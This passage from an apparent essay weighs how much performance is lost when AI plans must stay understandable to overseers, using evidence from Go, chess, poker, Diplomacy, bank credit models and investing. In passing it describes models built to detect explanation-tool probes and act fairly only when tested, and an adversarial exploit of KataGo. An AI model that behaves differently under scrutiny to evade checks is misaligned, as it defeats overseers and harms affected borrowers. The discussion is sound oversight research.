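MONA limits an AI to plans its overseer can follow, but nobody has measured how much this reduces performance on realistic work. The loss is easier to measure in games, where the rules determine who wins. Chess and Go programs have also been far stronger than people for years, so researchers have many superhuman plans to examine.

The gap between the best program and the best person is an upper limit on the comprehension cost, if strong players at least understand their own moves. The best understandable play is then at least as good as the best human play, and it may be better, because people can follow many moves that they would never have found.

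### Move 37 and the size of the gap

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against the Korean champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Go players had long taught that such a move gives the opponent too much secure territory along the side. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, so it could estimate how likely a person was to choose each move. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo's estimate for this move was 1 in 10,000.

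Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 describes how hard the move was to find, not how hard it is to understand. Go players can explain that AlphaGo gave up territory at the side for influence in the centre, but it is much harder to explain why that exchange was good on this board when it had been bad on so many others. AlphaGo's win also doesn't show how much an owner would have lost by refusing the move. That loss is the chance of winning after Move 37 minus the chance after the best ordinary move, and AlphaGo might well have won with the ordinary move.

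Over a whole game, small advantages add up to a large gap. Go players measure strength with Elo ratings, under which a player rated *d* points below an opponent should expect to score

*1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))*

of the available points. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has been rated above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Taken literally, the best human would win about one game in 1,600. The exact number means little, since DeepMind could only measure such a high rating in games between programs.

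The gap also grew quickly. In 2017 a version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* notes that AlphaGo Zero beat that same version 89–11 a few months later. The improvement made almost no difference against people, because the older version already won every game, but it gave a large advantage over a rival using the older version. A competitor limited to human-level play would have fallen further behind the strongest rival without playing any worse.

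### Chess endings without a summary

Computers can play chess perfectly when few pieces remain, using a *tablebase* that lists every such position with its result and the moves that achieve it. Programmers build a tablebase by working backwards from every possible checkmate, marking positions from which a player can force one until they find no more. Tablebases now cover positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In the longest win, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force mate.

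Nobody has found a summary of a win like that. The only known explanation for any particular move is that the tablebase has checked the alternatives. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé said of an earlier set of long wins that a grandmaster would handle them no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) also accept in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* that some chess moves may have no succinct explanation. An owner who refused to play such moves would probably draw a winning position, losing half a point.

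People have done better with shorter endings. In the late 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a king and queen against a king and rook defended by Ken Thompson's computer, which played from a tablebase. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, and Browne was allowed 50. The computer defended in ways he had never seen, and he failed. He studied the ending, tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. His method was much slower than the tablebase's but got the same result, so he lost no points by using it.

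The English grandmaster John Nunn later wrote several books that turned tablebase data into advice. He explained, for example, the ending of two bishops against a knight. Many writers had believed the knight could often hold a draw, until Thompson's tablebase showed that the bishops usually win. Some limits on understanding that look permanent may exist only because no expert has yet spent months on the problem. The 549-move win may remain beyond human understanding, but this rarely matters in practice, because such positions hardly ever arise and tournament rules let a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

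### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Nunn had to find the patterns himself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at Oxford and Google DeepMind tried to extract patterns automatically from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess from the rules alone. They then tested whether some of the world's best players could learn these patterns.

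AlphaZero's network converts each chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues looked for a concept in the form of another list of numbers, *v*, that gives every position a score, *v·z*. They took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with a worse line that it had considered. Then they searched for the *v* with the smallest total size that satisfies

*v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t*

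where z⁺ₜ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ₜ from the worse one. Keeping *v* small makes most of its entries zero, which discards irrelevant information. The same method, with the inequality reversed, finds things that AlphaZero avoids.

This produced many concepts that were already familiar or applied to only one position. To remove them, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished version in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A further check removed 27.1% of the remainder because they could be described about as well using numbers typical of human games as using numbers typical of AlphaZero's games.

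Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. The players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Every player improved, but by very different amounts. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

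AlphaZero's plan in one chess puzzle is hard to find, but its main reason can be explained in a few sentences. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it attacked a knight, and waited for Black to drive it back with a pawn. The bishop then went to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance had weakened the black king's defences, so several moves later White could profitably give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

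The study had no group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may just have prompted players to look for stranger moves. With only four players and about a hundred answers, the results are also imprecise. But the test was harder than the one an owner would face, because the grandmasters had to find new moves themselves, while an owner only has to follow a plan that the AI has already found. The grandmasters were among the best chess players alive, so the study doesn't show whether a less expert owner could follow the same plans.

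People may be able to learn from a program's moves even if its internal workings become harder to interpret. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could recover human ideas, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. This drop would trouble an owner who wanted to understand how the network works, but it doesn't necessarily make the moves harder to understand.

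### How far Go players caught up

Go offers evidence about a whole profession. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the superhuman program KataGo to judge them. They scored each move as

*100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)*

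A human's move scores 97% if it would give a 51% chance of winning and KataGo's choice would give 54%. The average score for human moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of strong programs in 2017.

Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier, and their new moves got better. Before 2016, the first move in a game that departed from every recorded game scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, these new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

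Access to the programs seems to have caused much of the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who could not use the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers who had it did. The programs kept getting stronger, but the same article cites an estimate that the players' gain levelled off at about two percentage points per move in less than two years.

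Shin and colleagues tested whether players had memorised the programs' moves without learning why they were good. Move quality rose even where memorised sequences would have been little help. It rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. It also rose after move 20, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before.

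Commenters on the essay *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* disagree about how much players understand. One argues that players have improved only before move 60, when they can imitate AI openings, and not in the later stages that decide the game. Shin and colleagues studied only the first 60 moves, so they can't show whether later play improved. They report gains up to move 50 but not for moves 51 to 60, which gives the commenter's claim some support. Players may have learned general lessons about openings that don't carry over to a complicated fight.

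The best human Go player can now beat a superhuman program with only a modest head start, at least under favourable conditions. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match where he began each game with two stones on the board, worth about 18.5 points. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he had five hours for the final game, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. He won that game by 11.5 points, losing only about seven points of his head start.

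The gap is probably larger than seven points. Shin Jinseo avoided fights because he was ahead, and the organisers had turned off some features that would have made KataGo more dangerous. In Frank Lantz's *Go Lives*, an interview about the match, the Go teacher Nate Morse says another strong program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its faster, casual games against professionals who get the same head start.

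Morse also thinks that Shin Jinseo calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, but that people still lack KataGo's ability to judge the resulting positions. After calculating two promising lines, a person may be unable to tell which leads to the better position. KataGo uses information from the whole board to estimate the final score far more accurately than people can. Suppose a player understands both lines and uses KataGo's estimate to choose between them. The plan is then understandable, but the player can't fully explain why it is better than the alternative. Much of the remaining gap may lie in choices of this kind.

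Superhuman programs also make mistakes that people can understand. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a Go program with a trick that other researchers had found. They had trained an AI to exploit the Go program KataGo. Pelrine slowly encircled one of his opponent's groups while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, and the program did not respond until too late. An owner who followed KataGo because of its record against professionals would have had no warning of this weakness.

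### The price of playing like a person

An owner who wants to predict an AI could require it to choose moves that people would choose. Making the AI weaker does not achieve this, because a weakened engine makes different mistakes from the ones people make. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes tests of 15 versions of the chess engine Stockfish, each limited to looking a certain number of moves ahead. The stronger versions generally predicted human moves better, even those of fairly weak players.

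Their own engine, Maia, learns from human games to predict players' moves and does not look ahead. It has nine versions, each trained on games by players of a different strength and most accurate near that level. Hamade and colleagues later matched the weakest version against Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, and Maia's score rounded to 0.0%.

This is the performance an engine loses by imitating a player at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site, blunders included. It is little evidence of how much an engine would lose by being understandable. A person could follow Leela's refutation of a blunder as easily as the blunder itself, and most owners would prefer the refutation.

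Other researchers have tried to keep the strength and lose less of the resemblance. In 2022 Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues introduced piKL, a way to pull an AI's choices towards those that people would make. Let τ(a) be the probability that a person plays move *a*, and Q(a) the value that the AI's search assigns to the move. Then piKL chooses each move with probability

*π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)*

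A large λ keeps the AI close to human habits, while a small λ lets it follow the search.

Suppose a familiar move has a 50% chance of winning and people play it 99% of the time, while a strange move has a 60% chance and people play it 1% of the time. If λ is 0.1, the AI plays the strange move only about 3% of the time and gives up nearly all of the strange move's advantage. If λ is 0.02, it plays the strange move about 60% of the time. At that same λ, a move as unlikely as Move 37 would have to raise the chance of winning by about 18 percentage points over a single familiar alternative before the AI chose it half the time.

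In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues found that adding some search to an imitation of human play made the AI both stronger and better at predicting people. This makes sense because people look ahead too, and an imitation without search misses tactics that a human would see. An AI at that level can improve without becoming less like a human player. The trade-off appears at higher levels of play, where more strength requires moves that few people would consider. Even there, λ trades strength against predictability, not against understanding. People could follow AlphaZero's detour with the bishop, even though a human would have been unlikely to play it.

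### Simple rules in poker

Poker players face the same problem as the owner of an opaque plan, because computers can calculate excellent strategies that are too large to remember. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta essentially solved two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, and their program's strategy fills terabytes of storage.

In a much smaller game, of a kind the mathematician John von Neumann analysed, we can calculate exactly how much a player loses by following a simple rule. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive a secret number between 0 and 1. The higher number wins. The first player can compare numbers at once or bet two more chips, in which case the second player must match the bet or fold. The first player does best by betting with numbers above 7/9, bluffing with numbers below 1/9, and comparing with numbers in between. If the second player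 also plays perfectly, by matching bets with numbers above 5/9, the first player wins an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand.

If the first player follows a simpler rule and never bluffs, their average winnings fall by only 1/81 of a chip per hand, as long as the second player doesn't notice. But a second player who does notice can fold all but the strongest hands. Betting then loses money on average, so the first player's best option is never to bet, which only breaks even. That gives up the full advantage of 1/9 of a chip per hand, nine times the earlier loss. A simplification can therefore do much more damage against an opponent who studies it than against one whose strategy is fixed.

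The perfect strategy is also easy to state and explain. If the first player never bluffed, nobody would pay to see a strong hand. The loss here comes from simplifying badly, not from requiring a strategy people can understand. Players who study full-size poker with computers often simplify more carefully, for example by learning one bet size where the computed strategy uses several. They can have the program solve the game again with only that size allowed and see how much they lose. The loss is often small because the new solution adjusts everything else to fit. Here too, searching among simple strategies works better than trimming a complicated one.

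However, perfect play is not always the best choice. Lantz points out that a strategy no one can exploit wins less than it could against a weak opponent. A player who understands that opponent well may win more with a cruder strategy.

### What people add to a chess engine

Correspondence chess tests whether human understanding still adds anything to a machine's play. Players have days for each move, and the main international federation lets them use engines. They still choose the openings and decide which lines their engines examine longest. They also look for positions that engines misjudge, such as a *fortress*, where one side is well behind but the other can't break through. These skills rarely win games any more because the opponent's engine nearly always finds a defence. At the highest level, well over nine in ten games now end in draws.

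The draws do not show that people add nothing, because chess is probably a draw with perfect play and two good engines leave little room for anyone to improve the result. For the same reason, requiring players to understand their moves may not worsen their results. If several moves hold the draw, a player can choose the one that is easiest to understand and still draw. An engine's rating could rise by hundreds of points without changing this. The requirement would do harm in positions where only one move holds the draw and nobody can explain it.

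Tasks outside games may have no such ceiling. An accelerator design could always be cheaper or more powerful, and a company can always earn more, so a stronger planner has more room to outperform a weaker one.

### When the stronger engine loses

All these costs are for an AI that carries out its whole plan itself. Hamade and colleagues tested strong chess engines that had to share the moves with a weaker partner. Two teams played each other, each pairing a strong engine with a copy of Maia that imitated a weak human. In one format, a coin toss before every move decided which partner would play it, and the partners could not consult each other. In the other, the strong engine named a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chose which piece of that type to move and where.

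One team had Leela as its strong engine, and the other had an engine that the researchers had designed to work with Maia. They made three such engines. The first added a search to Maia, so it looked ahead using a weak player's habits. The second worked out how each possible move would turn out, given who might play the next two moves. The third was a version of Leela trained in the team games.

All three beat Leela's team. With 50% meaning equal teams, the best score was about 66% in the coin-toss format and 60% in the other. The same engines did much worse against Leela in ordinary chess, where the best of the three scored 14% and the one that added a search to Maia scored 0.5%.

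The engine that looked two moves ahead owed its advantage to its weak partner's better moves. Its own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances each, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. Over one move by each partner, its team lost 0.21 points more than Leela's through the strong engine and 0.84 less through the weak one, a net gain of 0.63 points.

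Suppose a brilliant move leads to a 70% chance of winning if a strong player continues, but only 30% if a weak one does. A plainer move gives 62% with the strong player and 54% with the weak one. A strong player acting alone should choose the brilliant move, because the plainer one lowers the chance of winning by eight percentage points. If a coin toss decides who continues, the plainer move is better, with a 58% chance of winning against 50% for the brilliant one. Hamade and colleagues quote the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura making this kind of adjustment. When he names the piece and a weaker partner moves it, he often picks an inferior option that suits the partner.

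The comprehension cost is measured by what plans would actually bring about, and with a weak partner the brilliant move would bring about less, so the cost has not become negative. The loss in solo strength is real, but it is the wrong measure when people will have to carry on with the plan, repair it or take over in an emergency, as they often do. A hospital's treatment plan depends on nurses who may need to change it at night, and a clever schedule that nobody can adjust may fail the first day a machine breaks down.

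This experiment is limited evidence. It used Maia in place of people, and the engine that looked ahead had models of all the other players, which no AI will have for a real workforce. Some of that engine's advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team rather than helping the one on its own. Maia benefited from positions that a weak player could handle, whether or not a person could have explained how the game reached them.

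The board game Diplomacy gives stronger evidence because real people took part. Seven players control rival countries and need temporary allies to win. In 2021 researchers at Facebook trained an agent called DORA without any human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version, which has nobody to cooperate with. In the full game, its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human play. It had developed its own conventions about who supports whom, and these were little use among players who followed different ones.

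The researchers later used a form of piKL to keep an agent's strategy close to human play while it improved. They entered two such agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which nobody could send messages. Both agents averaged higher scores than every person who played more than two games. Staying close to human habits helped here because the other players responded according to what they recognised a move to mean.

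### How other plans differ from games

Every chess player knows the rules and can see the whole board, so the grandmasters who learned AlphaZero's ideas needed only new ways to use familiar pieces, not new facts. The owner of an accelerator, who lacks years of physics training, might gain much less from a short lesson.

Chess and Go may also exaggerate how much performance people give up by requiring plans they can understand. In these games, a strong engine can turn a tiny inaccuracy into a loss, but most plans don't face an opponent who examines every step for a weakness. A factory schedule that is 1% worse than the best possible one usually produces slightly less.

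The known goal matters even more. A player can adopt AlphaGo's moves without understanding them because the player only wants to win, and no legal move can harm anyone outside the game. The program can also play thousands of practice games, and losing one does no harm. A company whose AI finds a strange way to raise profits can't be sure the method is safe to adopt, as the hidden signals in the loan experiment showed.

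*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems. Go players had a strong reason to learn, a program that would judge any move they tried, and a problem that stayed the same for years. The owners of a business that changes its plans every month would have much less time to catch up.

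## Evidence from lending and investment

A bank's credit model is a plan in the sense that it is a rule for choosing who gets a loan. Lenders find out within a few years whether the rule worked, and US law has required them to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. They therefore have long experience of combining prediction with explanation. Investors have more freedom to use forecasts that nobody can explain, and some do.

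### What US regulators ask of a bank's models

For fifteen years large US banks worked under the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which meant that objective people who know the subject should look for a model's weaknesses and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

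The two regulators expected developers to document the theory behind a model and generally to support it with published research. They listed complexity among the factors that increase risk. If reviewers found serious deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use or tightly restrict it until the problems were fixed, and to reject it if they could not be. Developers of a neural network therefore had much more to justify than developers of a ten-line scorecard, though opaque models were not banned. The regulators required experts to understand the model's design and limits, but did not require anyone to follow the reasons for each loan.

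The regulators also warned that a bank's managers are unreliable critics of its models, because they seldom question a model whose results benefit them. An AI's owner may be just as slow to question a plan that appears to be making money.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the earlier threshold was $1 billion.

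The regulators now accept that examining a model's theory may be impractical. In such cases, they suggest using measures of interpretability or benchmarking the model against other models. The benchmarking option is a large concession, because a reviewer can compare two models' forecasts without understanding the reasons for either. Benchmarking therefore makes a model evaluable in Wei Dai's sense without making it understandable.

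SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, the kinds most likely to propose their own plans. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators intend to ask for information about how banks use both. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners were already bringing up AI during routine inspections by June.

In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI in general. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to classify a use of AI by what could go wrong rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of many factors, along with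 whether the bank can reverse a decision and how far the system acts alone. The law firm notes that the framework creates no new requirements. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework neglects the risk of algorithms denying credit without clear reasons.

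### Reasons for refusing a loan

A US lender that turns someone down must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered. The lender can't leave out a main reason, even when its connection with repayment is unclear, as it might be for the age of the applicant's car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. An applicant can therefore receive accurate reasons without learning how the model works.

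The CFPB accepts several ways for a lender to choose which reasons to give a refused applicant. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the averages are 45 points for income, 40 for card balances and 22 for length of residence, and the refused applicant gets 30, 10 and 20. The shortfalls are 15, 30 and 2, so the lender would name card balances first and income second.

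This is simple because the points add up. In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others, so lenders need a way to work out each factor's share of the result. Many use Shapley values, an idea from game theory. The method changes the factors one at a time from a reference applicant's values to the real applicant's, records how much each change alters the model's output, and averages over every possible order.

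The result can be correct and still mislead. Suppose a bank refuses someone who has a short credit history and high card balances. The bank might refuse only people with both problems, or anyone with either. If the reference applicant has neither problem, the Shapley method assigns half the responsibility to each problem in both cases. But in the first case the applicant could get the loan by fixing one problem, while in the second they would have to fix both.

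A lender can also deceive these tools on purpose. Some of the most popular ones test a model on artificial variations of real cases. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated in real cases but detected the artificial ones and treated them fairly. One of their demonstrations used German credit data.

Honest lenders can do better, but only if they choose their tools carefully. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University to test explanation tools from seven companies on credit models. Some reliably identified the factors behind a refusal, but the tools varied in quality and none was best at every task.

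In a 2022 circular, the CFPB warned lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that it withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, but it did not repeal the duty to give reasons. The changes to the same regulation that took effect on 21 July 2026 also left that duty in place. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes them as covering indirect discrimination, the discouraging of applicants and special lending programmes. Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. Banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). Seeing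 that data may still not tell customers why they were refused.

European law requires somewhat more. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts a case that began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the person responsible for such an assessment must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data they used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every computational step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This would show an applicant with two problems whether fixing one was enough.

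The EU's AI Act also treats AI systems that score individuals' credit as high-risk. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for lenders to interpret their output, and people can ask for the main elements of a decision. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. A revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers the right to get an explanation of an automated credit assessment and to have a person review it.

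Regulators disagree about how much explanation to demand. In a 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that existing explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. Yet they conclude that regulators may need to accept hard-to-explain models that perform better, provided banks have adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest limiting complex models to certain kinds of risk or setting a minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model calculates.

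### How much accuracy lenders give up

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a public competition for explainable models. It released data on about 10,000 people who had applied for loans secured on their homes. Entrants used 23 facts about each person to predict whether that person would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

Rudin's group at Duke entered a model with two layers. The first sorts the facts into themes, such as missed payments or use of available credit, and gives each theme a risk score. The second combines those scores into a final estimate. A loan officer can see which theme raised the estimate and which facts raised that theme's score. The group reported that the model was as accurate as neural networks.

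The winning team, from IBM, simplified much further. Its method can predict repayment from two rules, each with three conditions, that use an outside risk score, the number of accounts in good standing, and the share of available credit in use. Such rules get roughly 72% of cases right, against about 74% for the strongest methods on the same data. Requiring that people can trace the whole calculation therefore barely reduced accuracy here, while requiring that it fit in two sentences lowered it by about two percentage points.

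These figures come from one data set in which about half the people fell seriously behind on their payments, far more than in an ordinary loan portfolio. Before the competition began, FICO had also done much of the work of making the problem understandable by turning each person's credit record into a table of meaningful facts.

Other comparisons depend heavily on which simple model researchers choose. Banks have long used logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. It misses effects that appear only beyond a threshold or only in combination, as when high card balances matter much more for people with short credit histories. Machine learning methods that combine hundreds of decision trees can find such patterns and usually predict default better.

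Elena Dumitrescu and colleagues showed in 2022 that lenders can get much of this advantage without an opaque model. They trained very small decision trees, each using one or two facts, and added the resulting rules to a logistic regression, with a penalty to limit the number of rules. This model predicted default better than ordinary logistic regression and about as well as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many large trees. A bank that compared its old scorecard only with the random forest would therefore have overestimated how much accuracy it lost by using a model people can understand.

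More complex models do not always predict better. Björn Rafn Gunnarsson and colleagues found in 2021 that neural networks with several hidden layers predicted credit risk no better than networks with one. Repayment also depends on events that application forms don't record, such as illness, divorce and layoffs, and this noise makes a simple model more likely to be nearly as good as the best one.

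Small differences in accuracy can still be valuable. Using loans from a major Spanish bank, Andrés Alonso and José Manuel Carbó estimated that replacing a simpler regression with a large collection of decision trees could reduce the capital the bank had to hold by 12.4% to 17%. This would benefit the bank because capital is expensive, but it doesn't mean that defaults would fall by the same share. Part of the saving comes from estimating risk more precisely, and the saving depends on the rules that turn those estimates into capital requirements.

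General accuracy scores are also a poor measure of how much money a lender would gain from a complex model, because the lender gains only where the complex and simple models would make different decisions. If both would approve the safest 70% of applicants and refuse the riskiest 20%, they can differ in profit only on the remaining 10%. A complex model that is much better at ranking the safest borrowers might have a higher accuracy score without changing any lending decisions.

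Nearly all these studies are also limited because they have repayment data only for people who received loans, and lenders usually chose those people with a simple model or a loan officer's judgement. Nobody can observe whether a complex model would have found good borrowers among the people refused. The comparisons could therefore understate the complex model's value, since simple rules may judge those people least accurately. They could also overstate it, because the complex model might make confident mistakes about people unlike any in its data.

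### When requiring simple models is wasteful

Blattner and Spiess, with Scott Nelson of the University of Chicago, have asked when a regulator should insist on simple models. In their theory, a lender chooses the model and has somewhat different aims from the regulator. The lender might, for instance, care less about refusing people who would have repaid. The regulator can fully check a simple model but learn only a limited amount about a complex one.

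The theory shows that requiring simple models is wasteful if complex models perform sufficiently better and the lender's aims are close enough to the regulator's. Suppose that, by the regulator's measure, the best complex model is worth 100 and the best simple one 92. If the lender's aims are close to the regulator's, it might choose a complex model worth 97, and requiring the simple one would lose 5. If their aims are further apart, it might choose a complex model worth 80, and requiring the simple one would gain 12. The comprehension cost is 8 in both cases, so the regulator's decision depends on which complex model the lender would choose.

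The regulator can also allow complex models and ask for an explanation, but standard tools describe only what drives a model's predictions on average. Suppose past payments and income account for 95% of the variation in scores, and an applicant's postcode for the other 5%. A summary limited to two factors would leave out the postcode, even though the lender may be disadvantaging one ethnic group through it. Blattner and colleagues recommend explanations aimed at the suspected conflict, which here means asking what produces the difference in scores between groups. In theory, this can give the regulator the best possible outcome. In their tests on consumer lending, complex models with targeted checks did better than fully transparent ones for both the lender and the regulator.

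An AI's owner is in much the same position as this regulator, and could use the same approach when they know where the AI's aims might differ from their own. A bank regulator knows to look for racial disparities because there is a long history of them. Yudkowsky worries about an AI whose harmful aims nobody has guessed, and nobody can design a targeted check for those. He would also dispute the condition that the AI's aims be fairly close to its owner's.

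### Compliance work and the models banks never use

A bank may reject an opaque model, even one that predicts better, because getting it approved takes so much work. Orrick writes that SR 11-7 led banks to invest heavily in regular validation, documentation and organising reviews. Industry feedback suggested that people were applying the guidance more rigidly than regulators had intended, especially at small banks.

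Suppose a lender makes 80,000 loans a year, and 3% of borrowers default when it uses a simple model but 2.8% when it uses a complex one. The complex model prevents 160 defaults a year, which saves $960,000 if each default costs the lender $6,000. If validating and documenting the complex model costs an extra $1.2 million a year, the lender should keep the simple one. A lender ten times the size would save $9.6 million a year and would probably pay far less than ten times as much for the review.

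The saving from fewer defaults measures the comprehension cost, while the $1.2 million is the compliance expense. A lighter rule such as SR 26-2 can reduce the compliance expense without changing the comprehension cost. Better explanation tools might reduce both, because they help reviewers approve some models that could not otherwise have been used. Alonso and Carbó have tried to compare the two on a common scale by weighing a model's improvement in prediction against the difficulties it would create for supervisors.

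Nobody knows how many good models the rules have kept out of use. A bank has little reason to publish a model that its reviewers rejected, and a developer who expects a rejection may never build it. When US regulators asked banks about machine learning in 2021, some bankers feared that new rules would stop promising work on models that are hard to explain, according to *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*. They may have been right, but banks also had an interest in lighter regulation. Published comparisons of models don't show how many were lost this way, because researchers don't have to satisfy a bank's reviewers. The comparisons also leave out the improvements people make after finding errors in a model, such as those Rudin's team made in its work on New York's electrical grid.

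### Investors who accept opaque forecasts

Jim Simons's firm Renaissance Technologies is the best-known case of investors trading on patterns they could not explain. Gregory Zuckerman writes in his 2019 book about Simons that, by 1997, more than half of the signals the firm was finding were ones its staff did not fully understand. They were willing to trade on a signal if it passed their statistical tests and was not absurd. The firm's Medallion fund returned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018.

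Renaissance's record shows that investors can do extremely well without requiring an explanation for every signal they trade on. It leaves open how much the firm would have earned using only the signals it understood. Renaissance also had unusually good data and very low trading costs.

Research on stock prices allows a more direct comparison. Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu (2020) predicted the returns of nearly 30,000 US stocks over sixty years. They judged strategies by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by how much returns fluctuate. A strategy that bought the stocks a neural network ranked highest and bet against those it ranked lowest had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, more than twice that of a leading strategy based on a simple regression.

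This is some of the strongest evidence that using simple models can mean a large loss, but an investor could not have captured all of the extra profit from the complex ones. Doron Avramov and colleagues later found that much of the profit from such strategies came from stocks that are hard to trade, such as those of very small or financially distressed companies. The strategies also required such frequent trading that its costs would have offset a good part of the gains. And the simple regression used only a few facts about each company, so it was far from the best model a person could understand. Gu and colleagues found that their methods agreed on the most important signals, including recent price trends and how easily a stock trades.

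Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou made a bolder argument for complexity in a 2024 paper. They predicted the monthly return of the whole US stock market from 15 standard indicators, such as dividends relative to prices. They applied randomly chosen wave-shaped functions to the indicators to create as many as 12,000 new variables. They trained the model on only twelve months of data at a time, so it could have a thousand times as many parameters as observations.

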